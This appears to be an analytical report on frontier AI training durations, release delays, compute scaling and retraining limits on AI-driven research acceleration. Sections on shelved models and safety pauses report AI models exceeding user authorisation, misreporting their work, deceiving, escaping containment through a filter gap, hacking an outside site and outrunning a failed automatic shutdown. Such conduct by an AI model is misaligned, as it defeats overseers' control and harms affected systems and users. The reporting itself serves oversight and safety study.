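A developer can forecast the length of a training run correctly and still misjudge the release date by months. Epoch AI's list gives an outside estimate of 95 days for GPT-4's training run. According to OpenAI's technical report, training finished in August 2022, and OpenAI released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. If the run began in May, it took up less than a third of the time between its start and the release. A 17 per cent overrun, like that of Llama 3.1 405B, would have added only about 16 days.

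For Olmo 3 Think, by contrast, pretraining took about 47 of the 56 days, so a good forecast of pretraining time also gave a good estimate of when the model would be ready. The Allen Institute for AI needed only half a day for evaluation and merging. OpenAI had far more to test because it was preparing a much more capable model for a commercial product.

### From cluster to product

Going from a new cluster to a product on sale takes five stages, and developers have published durations for only some of them.

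| Stage | Documented durations |
|---|---|
| Waiting for chips | Seldom disclosed |
| Pretraining | 47 days for Olmo 3, 54 for DeepSeek-V3, and 89 to 104 for the largest language models on Epoch AI's list (some are estimates) |
| Post-training | 9 days for Olmo 3, about 10 for EngGPT2 |
| Safety testing | About 7 months for GPT-4, including post-training; 25 to 35 days for GPT-6 Astra, counted from one risk finding to release |
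| Launch | Seldom disclosed |

How long a training run waits for chips depends on how much of a cluster it needs. Large sites open in phases, so a small run can start once the first phase opens, while a run that needs the whole site has to wait for the last.

The range for GPT-6 Astra comes from three dates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the day the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) puts the release in September, and customers were using the model heavily by the 11th. The range covers only part of the testing, because OpenAI had also delayed some of the model's development while it tested additional safeguards. It has not published a total.

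Adding up the lengths of the stages can overestimate the time to release, because some stages overlap. OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so some safety testing happens before training ends.

Serving a finished model to customers also takes chips. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A developer without enough spare capacity has to delay the launch, limit access or take chips from research.

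Competitors also affect release dates. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* described the expected December 2025 release of GPT-5.2 as a likely response to Google's Gemini 3, which had beaten OpenAI's best models on benchmarks. A developer can bring a launch forward only if its model is nearly ready, so competition probably moves release dates by weeks more often than by months.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

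OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. The comparison covers only final training runs and relies on outside estimates of compute for both models.

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers developed the reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it was far cheaper because post-training used so little compute to begin with.

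Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

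Using a tenth of the compute also saves time. On the same chips at the same speed, a 90-day pretraining run would take nine days.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and probably obtained a stronger model, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate a very large number of answers, which uses chips inefficiently, and each answer takes more compute when the model is larger. The developer also has to run experiments to find settings that work, and to design and collect suitable training tasks.

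OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model soon. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was probably an attempt at GPT-5, in February 2025, and GPT-5 a little over five months later, in August. A larger pretraining run would have taken several months, with post-training still to come, so it could hardly have fitted between the two releases.

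This is an outside inference about OpenAI's motives. Another plausible explanation is that a smaller model costs less to run for customers. Epoch AI accepts that this may have mattered but notes that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. However, OpenAI would have had to finish the large model first, which weakens that reply. Serving costs and the deadline both favoured a small model, and the public evidence can't show how much each contributed.

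Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop once experiments are included. Based on press reports of OpenAI's spending projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Whether GPT-6 reversed the trend

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep using so little compute for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if post-training starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it reaches 10 per cent after four months and equals pretraining after eight. From that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the model's total compute, and further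 gains require a much larger budget.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but no public figure exists for its training compute. The company's spending suggests that the prediction was right. If OpenAI divided its 2026 compute budget as in earlier years, its final training runs cost about $2.5 billion in total. A fifth of that is $500 million, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cost, and computing power was cheaper in 2026 than in 2024. GPT-6 would therefore have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if it took a small share of the year's spending on final runs.

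The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 is weaker evidence, because better methods also lower the loss. Epoch AI raised two doubts about its prediction. A shortage of good text or reinforcement-learning tasks might limit compute. The answer might also depend on how training compute is defined, since it is unclear whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote its training data.

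### Several releases from one pretrained model

At the end of pretraining, the developer saves the model's parameters. It can then post-train any number of copies differently, or continue reinforcement learning on a released model. It can release each result as a product with its own name, without another pretraining run.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 less than a month later, in January 2025. Both came from the same pretrained model, which had taken 54 days to train. Similarly, Olmo 3.1 needed only three more weeks of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 and no new pretraining.

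OpenAI seems to have used one base model for GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites figures from Kaplan's article that put o1 level with GPT-4o, at about 0.904. On Anthropic's capability index, o1 scores 142.5, between the other two. Equal losses do not prove a shared base, but they would be a strange coincidence without one. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so a single pretraining run may have supported nearly a year of progress.

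The interval between releases is a poor guide to the length of a training run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month later. gw estimates that five to six months separated two of OpenAI's pretrained models that year. Runs can overlap, so the estimate doesn't rule out a separate pretraining run for each release, but further post-training of an existing model is a simpler explanation for updates a month apart.

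A long gap between releases is just as hard to interpret, because the developer may have spent it on a long pretraining run, a failed run, or testing a finished model. Release dates are useful for measuring how often customers get a better product, but they are poor evidence of training time unless the developer also discloses which base model each product uses.

### Schedules that slipped

A forecaster could have predicted the GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exactly and still gotten its release date wrong. Meta presented the model in April 2025, while it was still training, and had not released it by September. Epoch AI noted that month that Behemoth had used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating the best competing models on benchmarks. Meta therefore had little to gain from adding it to the two smaller Llama 4 models it had already released,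 which cost less to run.

The three delays in the next table are better documented, because the companies gave reasons for them.

| Plan | Original date | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | OpenAI cancelled it on 28 September | The model went beyond its instructions and reported its work poorly |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | Anthropic moved the start to January 2027 at the earliest | Alignment and the security of the weights |
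| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Not published | On hold in August 2026 | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |

GPT-6.1 Astra was weeks from release when OpenAI shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and for telling the user what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in the model. Training faults usually show up during the run, in the loss or the logs, but these problems concerned how the finished model behaved when using tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI could therefore measure them properly only late in the schedule, close to release.

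Anthropic's delay came before pretraining began, so it pushes back every later stage by at least six weeks unless the company shortens one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic said no safety incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI had paused training in September after a series of such incidents.

### Pauses for safety

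OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

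On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter that kept it off the internet and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation, and tool use for its most capable models.

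Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had used the break to let teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident, but OpenAI announced it only on 25 September.

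Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the pause again in a 30 November OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. The Rupture Brief quotes them as writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They had a reason to stress this cost, since the essay calls for safety standards that would also bind their competitors, but it is plausible that the pause cost OpenAI something. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $53 million over 11 days, although OpenAI could have used some of its chips for other work.

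The 11-day figure also understates the delay for at least one model. OpenAI will not continue training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run with better alignment methods. It will lose all the progress from the abandoned run, whose length it has not disclosed.

A model affected by both pauses would have lost 25 days. Llama 3.1 405B lost less than 10 per cent of its time to all stoppages, or at most nine days in 89. Spare chips and faster restarts reduce the time lost to hardware failures, but not the time lost when a company halts all its most capable models at once. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Two pauses are too few to estimate a rate, but a planner at a frontier company can no longer assume there will be none.

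Monitoring slows training even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute that monitored models use to write text. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning set-up used 64 of its 80 chips to generate answers. Monitoring those answers at OpenAI's rate would take the equivalent of 13 more chips, or 16 per cent more. Without extra chips, a 60-day run would take about 70 days. OpenAI may divide its chips differently, and it notes that the overhead varies a lot between jobs.

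Altman expects such delays to matter more. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes him as saying in August that confidence in safety would "increasingly set the pace of AI progress". According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026), he told the UN Security Council in November that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for human control. A company that followed this rule would need time for safety work before pretraining as well as after it.

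*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's commitment that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule does not restrict when that model is released, but it could slightly delay the next one if the new model would have sped up the research from its first day.

### Models that stay inside the company

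Some finished models may never reach customers. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

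The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. However, the claim about capability has public support because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

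Withheld models distort release histories, because nobody can measure the full delay between training and release for a model that has not come out. Suppose a company finishes three models in the same month and releases one after two months and another after four, while the third is still unreleased after eight. The average delay for the two released models is three months, but the average for all three is already 4.7 months and still rising. An outsider who used the delays of released models to predict the next release would expect it too early and underestimate the capability of the company's best model.

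## How far more chips can replace more time

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU × length of the run

If the largest runs stay at three to four months, as they seem to have since GPT-4, all further growth has to come from the other three factors. Epoch AI measured how fast these factors have grown since 2018 in models that ranked among the ten largest of their time.

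| Quantity | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | about 27% |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For run length, that is ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41), or about a third. The table leaves out MFU because only 22 of the models had an estimate. In those models, MFU rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

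### Growth without longer runs

Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. Over roughly the same period, the length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. If run length had stayed constant, compute would have grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Over three years, compute grows 125-fold at the first rate and about 46-fold at the second.

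On these figures, run length accounts for ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5, or 21 per cent, of the growth rather than a third. The share is lower because runs lengthened faster in the sample that starts in 2018, and because the 1.4 and the 5 come from different sets of models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an undated draft, calculates how much computing each model's hardware could have done in exactly one year. That amount grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3, so 3.6 is a reasonable but imprecise central guess.

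Recent growth may have been slower still. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 48 times the estimate for GPT-4, three and a half years earlier, or growth of 3 times a year. Both figures are probably estimates from outside OpenAI, and other companies or unreleased models may have used more compute.

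OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in the Japanese blog article *AGI一歩手前のAstraは1,400本のラックスケールシステムGB200 NVL72でトレーニング（想像図あり）。AIデータセンター・インフラ案件として世界最高峰* (今泉, 2026). Each chip has a BF16 peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an MFU of 30 to 50 per cent, 100,000 of them would take 93 to 154 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, or less if much of the work was in FP8. This fits outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. Huang added that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next. If they are at least as fast, OpenAI could use four times Astra's compute without a longer run.

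### Why larger batches stop helping

Suppose a developer wants to finish a 90-day run in 45 days with twice as many chips. The updates must happen in sequence because each one starts from the parameters the last one produced. The developer can put more text into each update, so that the run needs fewer of them, or divide each update among more chips, so that it takes less time. With either method, adding more chips eventually stops shortening the run.

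An update averages the corrections suggested by all the tokens in its batch. In a small batch the average is noisy, and more text makes it better. Once the average is accurate, extra text adds little. The batch size at which returns start to diminish quickly is called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

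improvement per update = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + B ÷ b)

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch and B is the critical batch size. The table extends this to a whole run, assuming that the gains from separate updates add together.

| Batch size | Improvement per update, share of maximum | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 20% | 5 | 1.25 |
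| Critical | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times critical | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 times critical | 94% | 1.06 | 17 |

A developer training at a quarter of the critical batch size can quadruple its chips and its batch and finish in 40 per cent of the time, using 60 per cent more compute. Quadrupling both again, from the critical size, cuts the time by 38 per cent but multiplies the compute by 2.5. Beyond that, extra chips save little time.

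The critical batch size rises as a model improves. A good model's remaining errors are subtle, so it takes more text to tell which way to adjust the parameters. If the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the loss above the floor, it grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute. A run with 100 times the compute could then use batches 2.2 times as large. But the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so the run would train on 10 times as many tokens and need 4.6 times as many updates. To finish in the same number of days, each update would have to take less than a quarter as long.

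The sixth root is a conjecture. Researchers at DeepSeek found faster growth, close to the cube root, which would require only 2.2 times as many updates. Many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the more cautious sixth root as their baseline.

### Why smaller pieces slow the chips down

Dividing an update among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, and smaller pieces need more data per calculation. The multiplication can be pictured as a cube, with its volume representing the calculations and its faces representing the numbers to be moved. Cutting the cube into eight equal cubes, one per chip, gives each chip an eighth of the calculations but a quarter of the data, so the data needed per calculation doubles.

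An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Square matrices must have sides of about 900 or more to keep its arithmetic units busy. The links between servers are much slower than the chip's memory, so they require even larger matrices.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find the run size at which these overheads become serious. It treats a language model as a stack of matrix multiplications and sets the model's size and amount of training text by the 20-to-1 rule. For a given amount of compute, it searches the possible parallel configurations for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The table shows the run size at which MFU falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

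| Nvidia chip | Dense model, FLOP | Mixture-of-experts model, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older A100. An H100 server calculates about three times as fast as an A100 server, but its network is only twice as fast, so it is harder to keep supplied with data.

Past this point a developer can still add chips, at lower utilisation, until it reaches a limit set by latency, the minimum time an operation takes however small the operation is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this at 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication and its communication. With 100 layers and four such multiplications in sequence per layer, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens each, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for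 a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By the 6ND rule, this run would use 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the most that any number of chips could complete in that time.

### How short a run could be

These limits also show how far a developer could shorten a run of a given size. In a simplified version of the model, the compute of the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, because a longer run allows a larger model, which can keep more chips busy. On H100s, a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months becomes 5 × 10²⁷ in six weeks and about 2 × 10²⁷ in one month. A dense model with Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP could train efficiently in about 20 days. If latency were the only limit, the run could be as short as about 14 hours.

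The 20-day estimate assumes batches of 4 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's step time and daily throughput imply batches of about 63 million tokens, 16 times as large, which cuts the shortest efficient run by the same factor in the simplified model. But DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, not 20. For the same compute, that means fewer active parameters and more tokens, which makes the shortest run 4.5 times as long. Together, these changes reduce the 20 days to about six. That is optimistic, because DeepSeek may have exceeded the critical batch size and wasted some compute.

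Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. The batch size matters most. If it can grow as fast as DeepSeek's researchers found, the H100 limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. Better hardware helps less. Cutting every delay tenfold raises the limit to 10²⁹, and linking all the chips as fast as those within one server raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Both changes together raise it to 5 × 10³¹, but they doubt that this is realistic. Nvidia's fastest links now connect more GPUs, with 72 in each of the racks used for Astra compared with eight in each of the simulation's H100 servers.

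The largest runs known in 2026 are well below these limits. Astra used about a twentieth of the compute at which H100s become inefficient. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, although a commenter points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028 if compute grows 5 times a year from Astra's level, and in early 2029 if it grows 3.6 times a year.

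Other obstacles would probably come first. At an MFU of 40 per cent, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days takes about 6.5 million H100s. The simulator assumes that chips never fail, but at the failure rate seen in training Llama 3.1 405B, a cluster of that size would be interrupted every 28 seconds. It would also need as much hardware as nine sites like Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

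### Training across several data centres

A developer that needs more chips than one site can hold has to split the run across several. Electricity is a major limit on the size of a site, because few places can supply several gigawatts to a single customer. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) describes data centres that secure their own power plants so that they don't rely only on a utility, and counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for such plants. Splitting a run across sites is another way around the problem, since each site then needs less power.

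The largest sites are not growing fast enough to replace longer runs. For training compute to grow 5 times a year with no change in run length or MFU, clusters must also grow 5 times a year. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The sites planned as of June 2026 imply slower growth of 2.2 times a year, from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028.

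For now, one site is enough for a run like Astra's, which used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the largest site's capacity. But a developer may not have the whole site to itself, or its free chips may be in different places. Epoch AI's draft names two models from 2025 that their developers trained on several clusters, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evidence for 2026 is thinner, and Huang's post does not give the location of Astra's chips. However, OpenAI and Microsoft share two sites, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which in June 2026 had the equivalent of about 740,000 and 450,000 H100s, together more than any single site at the time.

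The slowdown depends on how the developer divides the work between sites. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Tensor parallelism between the sites would add hundreds of these delays to every update. With data parallelism, the sites exchange corrections only once per update, so the delay itself hardly matters.

The amount of data can still be a problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every site has to send and receive 2 terabytes per update. A link of 10 terabits per second would take 1.6 seconds, or 8 per cent of a 20-second update like DeepSeek-V3's. A link with a tenth of that capacity would take 16 seconds and nearly double the length of the run, unless most of the transfer overlapped with computation. Mixture-of-experts models are at a disadvantage because the sites must exchange corrections for all the parameters,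 not only the active ones.

The critical batch size also limits the benefit of adding sites. If the batch stays the same, each site processes less text per update but has to exchange just as much data. The developer can avoid this only with larger batches, which stop helping beyond the critical size.

### The room left in the world's chips

Even if a run can use chips anywhere, a company can only use those it can get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that a chip starts work three months after its sale. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total for research, training and serving customers. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five leading developers:

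| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI developers, to running open models and to systems that recommend content or generate images.

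The leading companies can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This competition has raised prices, and by May a GPU-hour cost about 30 per cent more than at the start of the year.

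Companies cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. The total may well grow more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, the two companies would reach 80 per cent in about three years. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, which would bring them to 80 per cent in less than two and a half years.

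A developer can also give one run a larger share of its existing chips. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 15 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Using half of that compute for a single run would have made the cluster about three and a half times as large. However, OpenAI would have had to stop nearly all its experiments during the run, and it could make this gain only once.

After that, a leading company's compute can grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion by 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic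 growth. If spending levelled off, companies would keep adding new and faster chips, so their stock would still grow for years, but training compute would grow by much less than 5 times a year.

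## Whether training time limits faster progress

When compute grows more slowly, progress depends more on better training methods. Most improvements to pretraining reach users only after a developer has trained a new model with them, which takes about three months for the largest models. A developer that trains these models one after another can finish a new generation only about once every three months, even if researchers find improvements faster.

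While people do the research, the wait for a model to finish training need not slow progress. A developer with enough chips could start a three-month run every month and finish one every month, each using methods three months old. If AI systems do the research, better models find better methods, which produce better models, and progress speeds up even without more chips. The wait matters more in this case because the next round of research depends on a model that is still in training. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, name two bottlenecks that could slow this loop: the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power that experiments need. They find possible ways around both.

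### One extra doubling

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated the effect of retraining in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimate starts from N, the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of improvement doubles. Davidson puts N at very roughly 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

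Doubling the pace means producing each generation in half the time. If a generation consists of research followed by training, both steps have to take half as long. After N doublings, the research does. The developer can halve the training time with one more doubling, by training an equally good model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after N + 1 doublings, and acceleration takes longer by a factor of

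(N + 1) ÷ N

Retraining makes acceleration take 20 per cent longer if N is 5, 10 per cent longer if N is 10, and 50 per cent longer if N is 2. If N were 1, meaning software had to double only once, acceleration would take twice as long. Retraining therefore slows the most extreme scenarios most.

This works only if the same chips can finish a run with half the compute in half the time, which is still physically possible for runs of today's size. The optimal run length under Epoch AI's 1 ÷ g formula also gets shorter when algorithms improve faster.

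### Two generations, worked through

Suppose a developer spends 270 days on research and then 90 days on training, so each generation of models takes 360 days. If AI systems make the research ten times as fast, it takes 27 days and each generation takes 117, so the overall pace is about three times as fast. Even instant research could only make the pace four times as fast, because the 90-day training run would remain.

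Now suppose that each round of research makes training eight times as efficient, which is three doublings. The developer can use all three to train a better model, or use one to cut the run to 45 days. The table shows both plans on the same cluster. Effective compute is the run's compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, relative to the original model.

| Plan | First new model | Effective compute | Second new model | Effective compute |
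|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 90-day run | Day 117 | 8 times | Day 234 | 64 times |
| Cut the run to 45 days | Day 72 | 4 times | Day 144 | 32 times |

The shorter run halves each model's effective compute, but this loss does not compound across generations, and the developer saves 45 days in each one. On day 216 it finishes a third model with 256 times the original's effective compute, 18 days before the developer with the longer run reaches 64 times. The example leaves out how better models speed up research, which would widen the gap.

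### If long runs have not yet shortened

Forethought also simulated the loop in a spreadsheet. The simulation begins when a developer has just spent 100 days training the first model that can do all AI research. Software efficiency is already doubling about once a month by then, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The simulation ends when capability reaches infinity, a mathematical end point that a real system would never reach.

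| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process more than three times as long after a 100-day run, far more than the 20 per cent increase from the simple formula. Part of the difference arises because the spreadsheet splits compute equally between research and training when it includes retraining, but otherwise puts all of it into research. Halving the research compute would by itself roughly double the time, which accounts for nearly all the slowdown in the 30-day case.

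The rest comes from the size of the first run. The developer keeps training the existing model, and at first the new training adds little to the 100 days of training it has already had. According to the note's table, effective compute reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200, although the note's text gives 100 times after 200 days. A new design would have to start from zero, and the researcher Ege Erdil has built a version of the spreadsheet that assumes this.

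The formula assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives before they have done so. The evidence so far looks closer to the spreadsheet's assumption, since the largest runs still seem to take three to four months.

Training also seems to take up more of the interval between models than it did, leaving less for research. When Davidson wrote, frontier models came out one to two years apart, so a three-month run filled between an eighth and a quarter of the gap. gw estimates that OpenAI's two pretrained models of 2026 came five to six months apart, so a run of three to four months would fill between half and four-fifths of the gap. If the runs did not overlap, OpenAI could shorten the interval further only by shortening its runs or training several models at once. However, the recent figures come from only one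 pair of models.

Both of Forethought's calculations leave out improvements that need no new pretraining, such as further reinforcement learning or cheaper ways to run a model. Retraining therefore sets a minimum time between pretrained models, but progress can continue between them, as it did from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

The other bottleneck, compute for experiments, may matter more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. But a shortage could appear later. Some new methods may also work only in larger runs, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson calls an AI-driven acceleration more likely than before but far from inevitable.

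### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

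| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The differences look small because they apply to single tokens. Over a passage of 100 tokens, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the exact text about 3 million times as likely.

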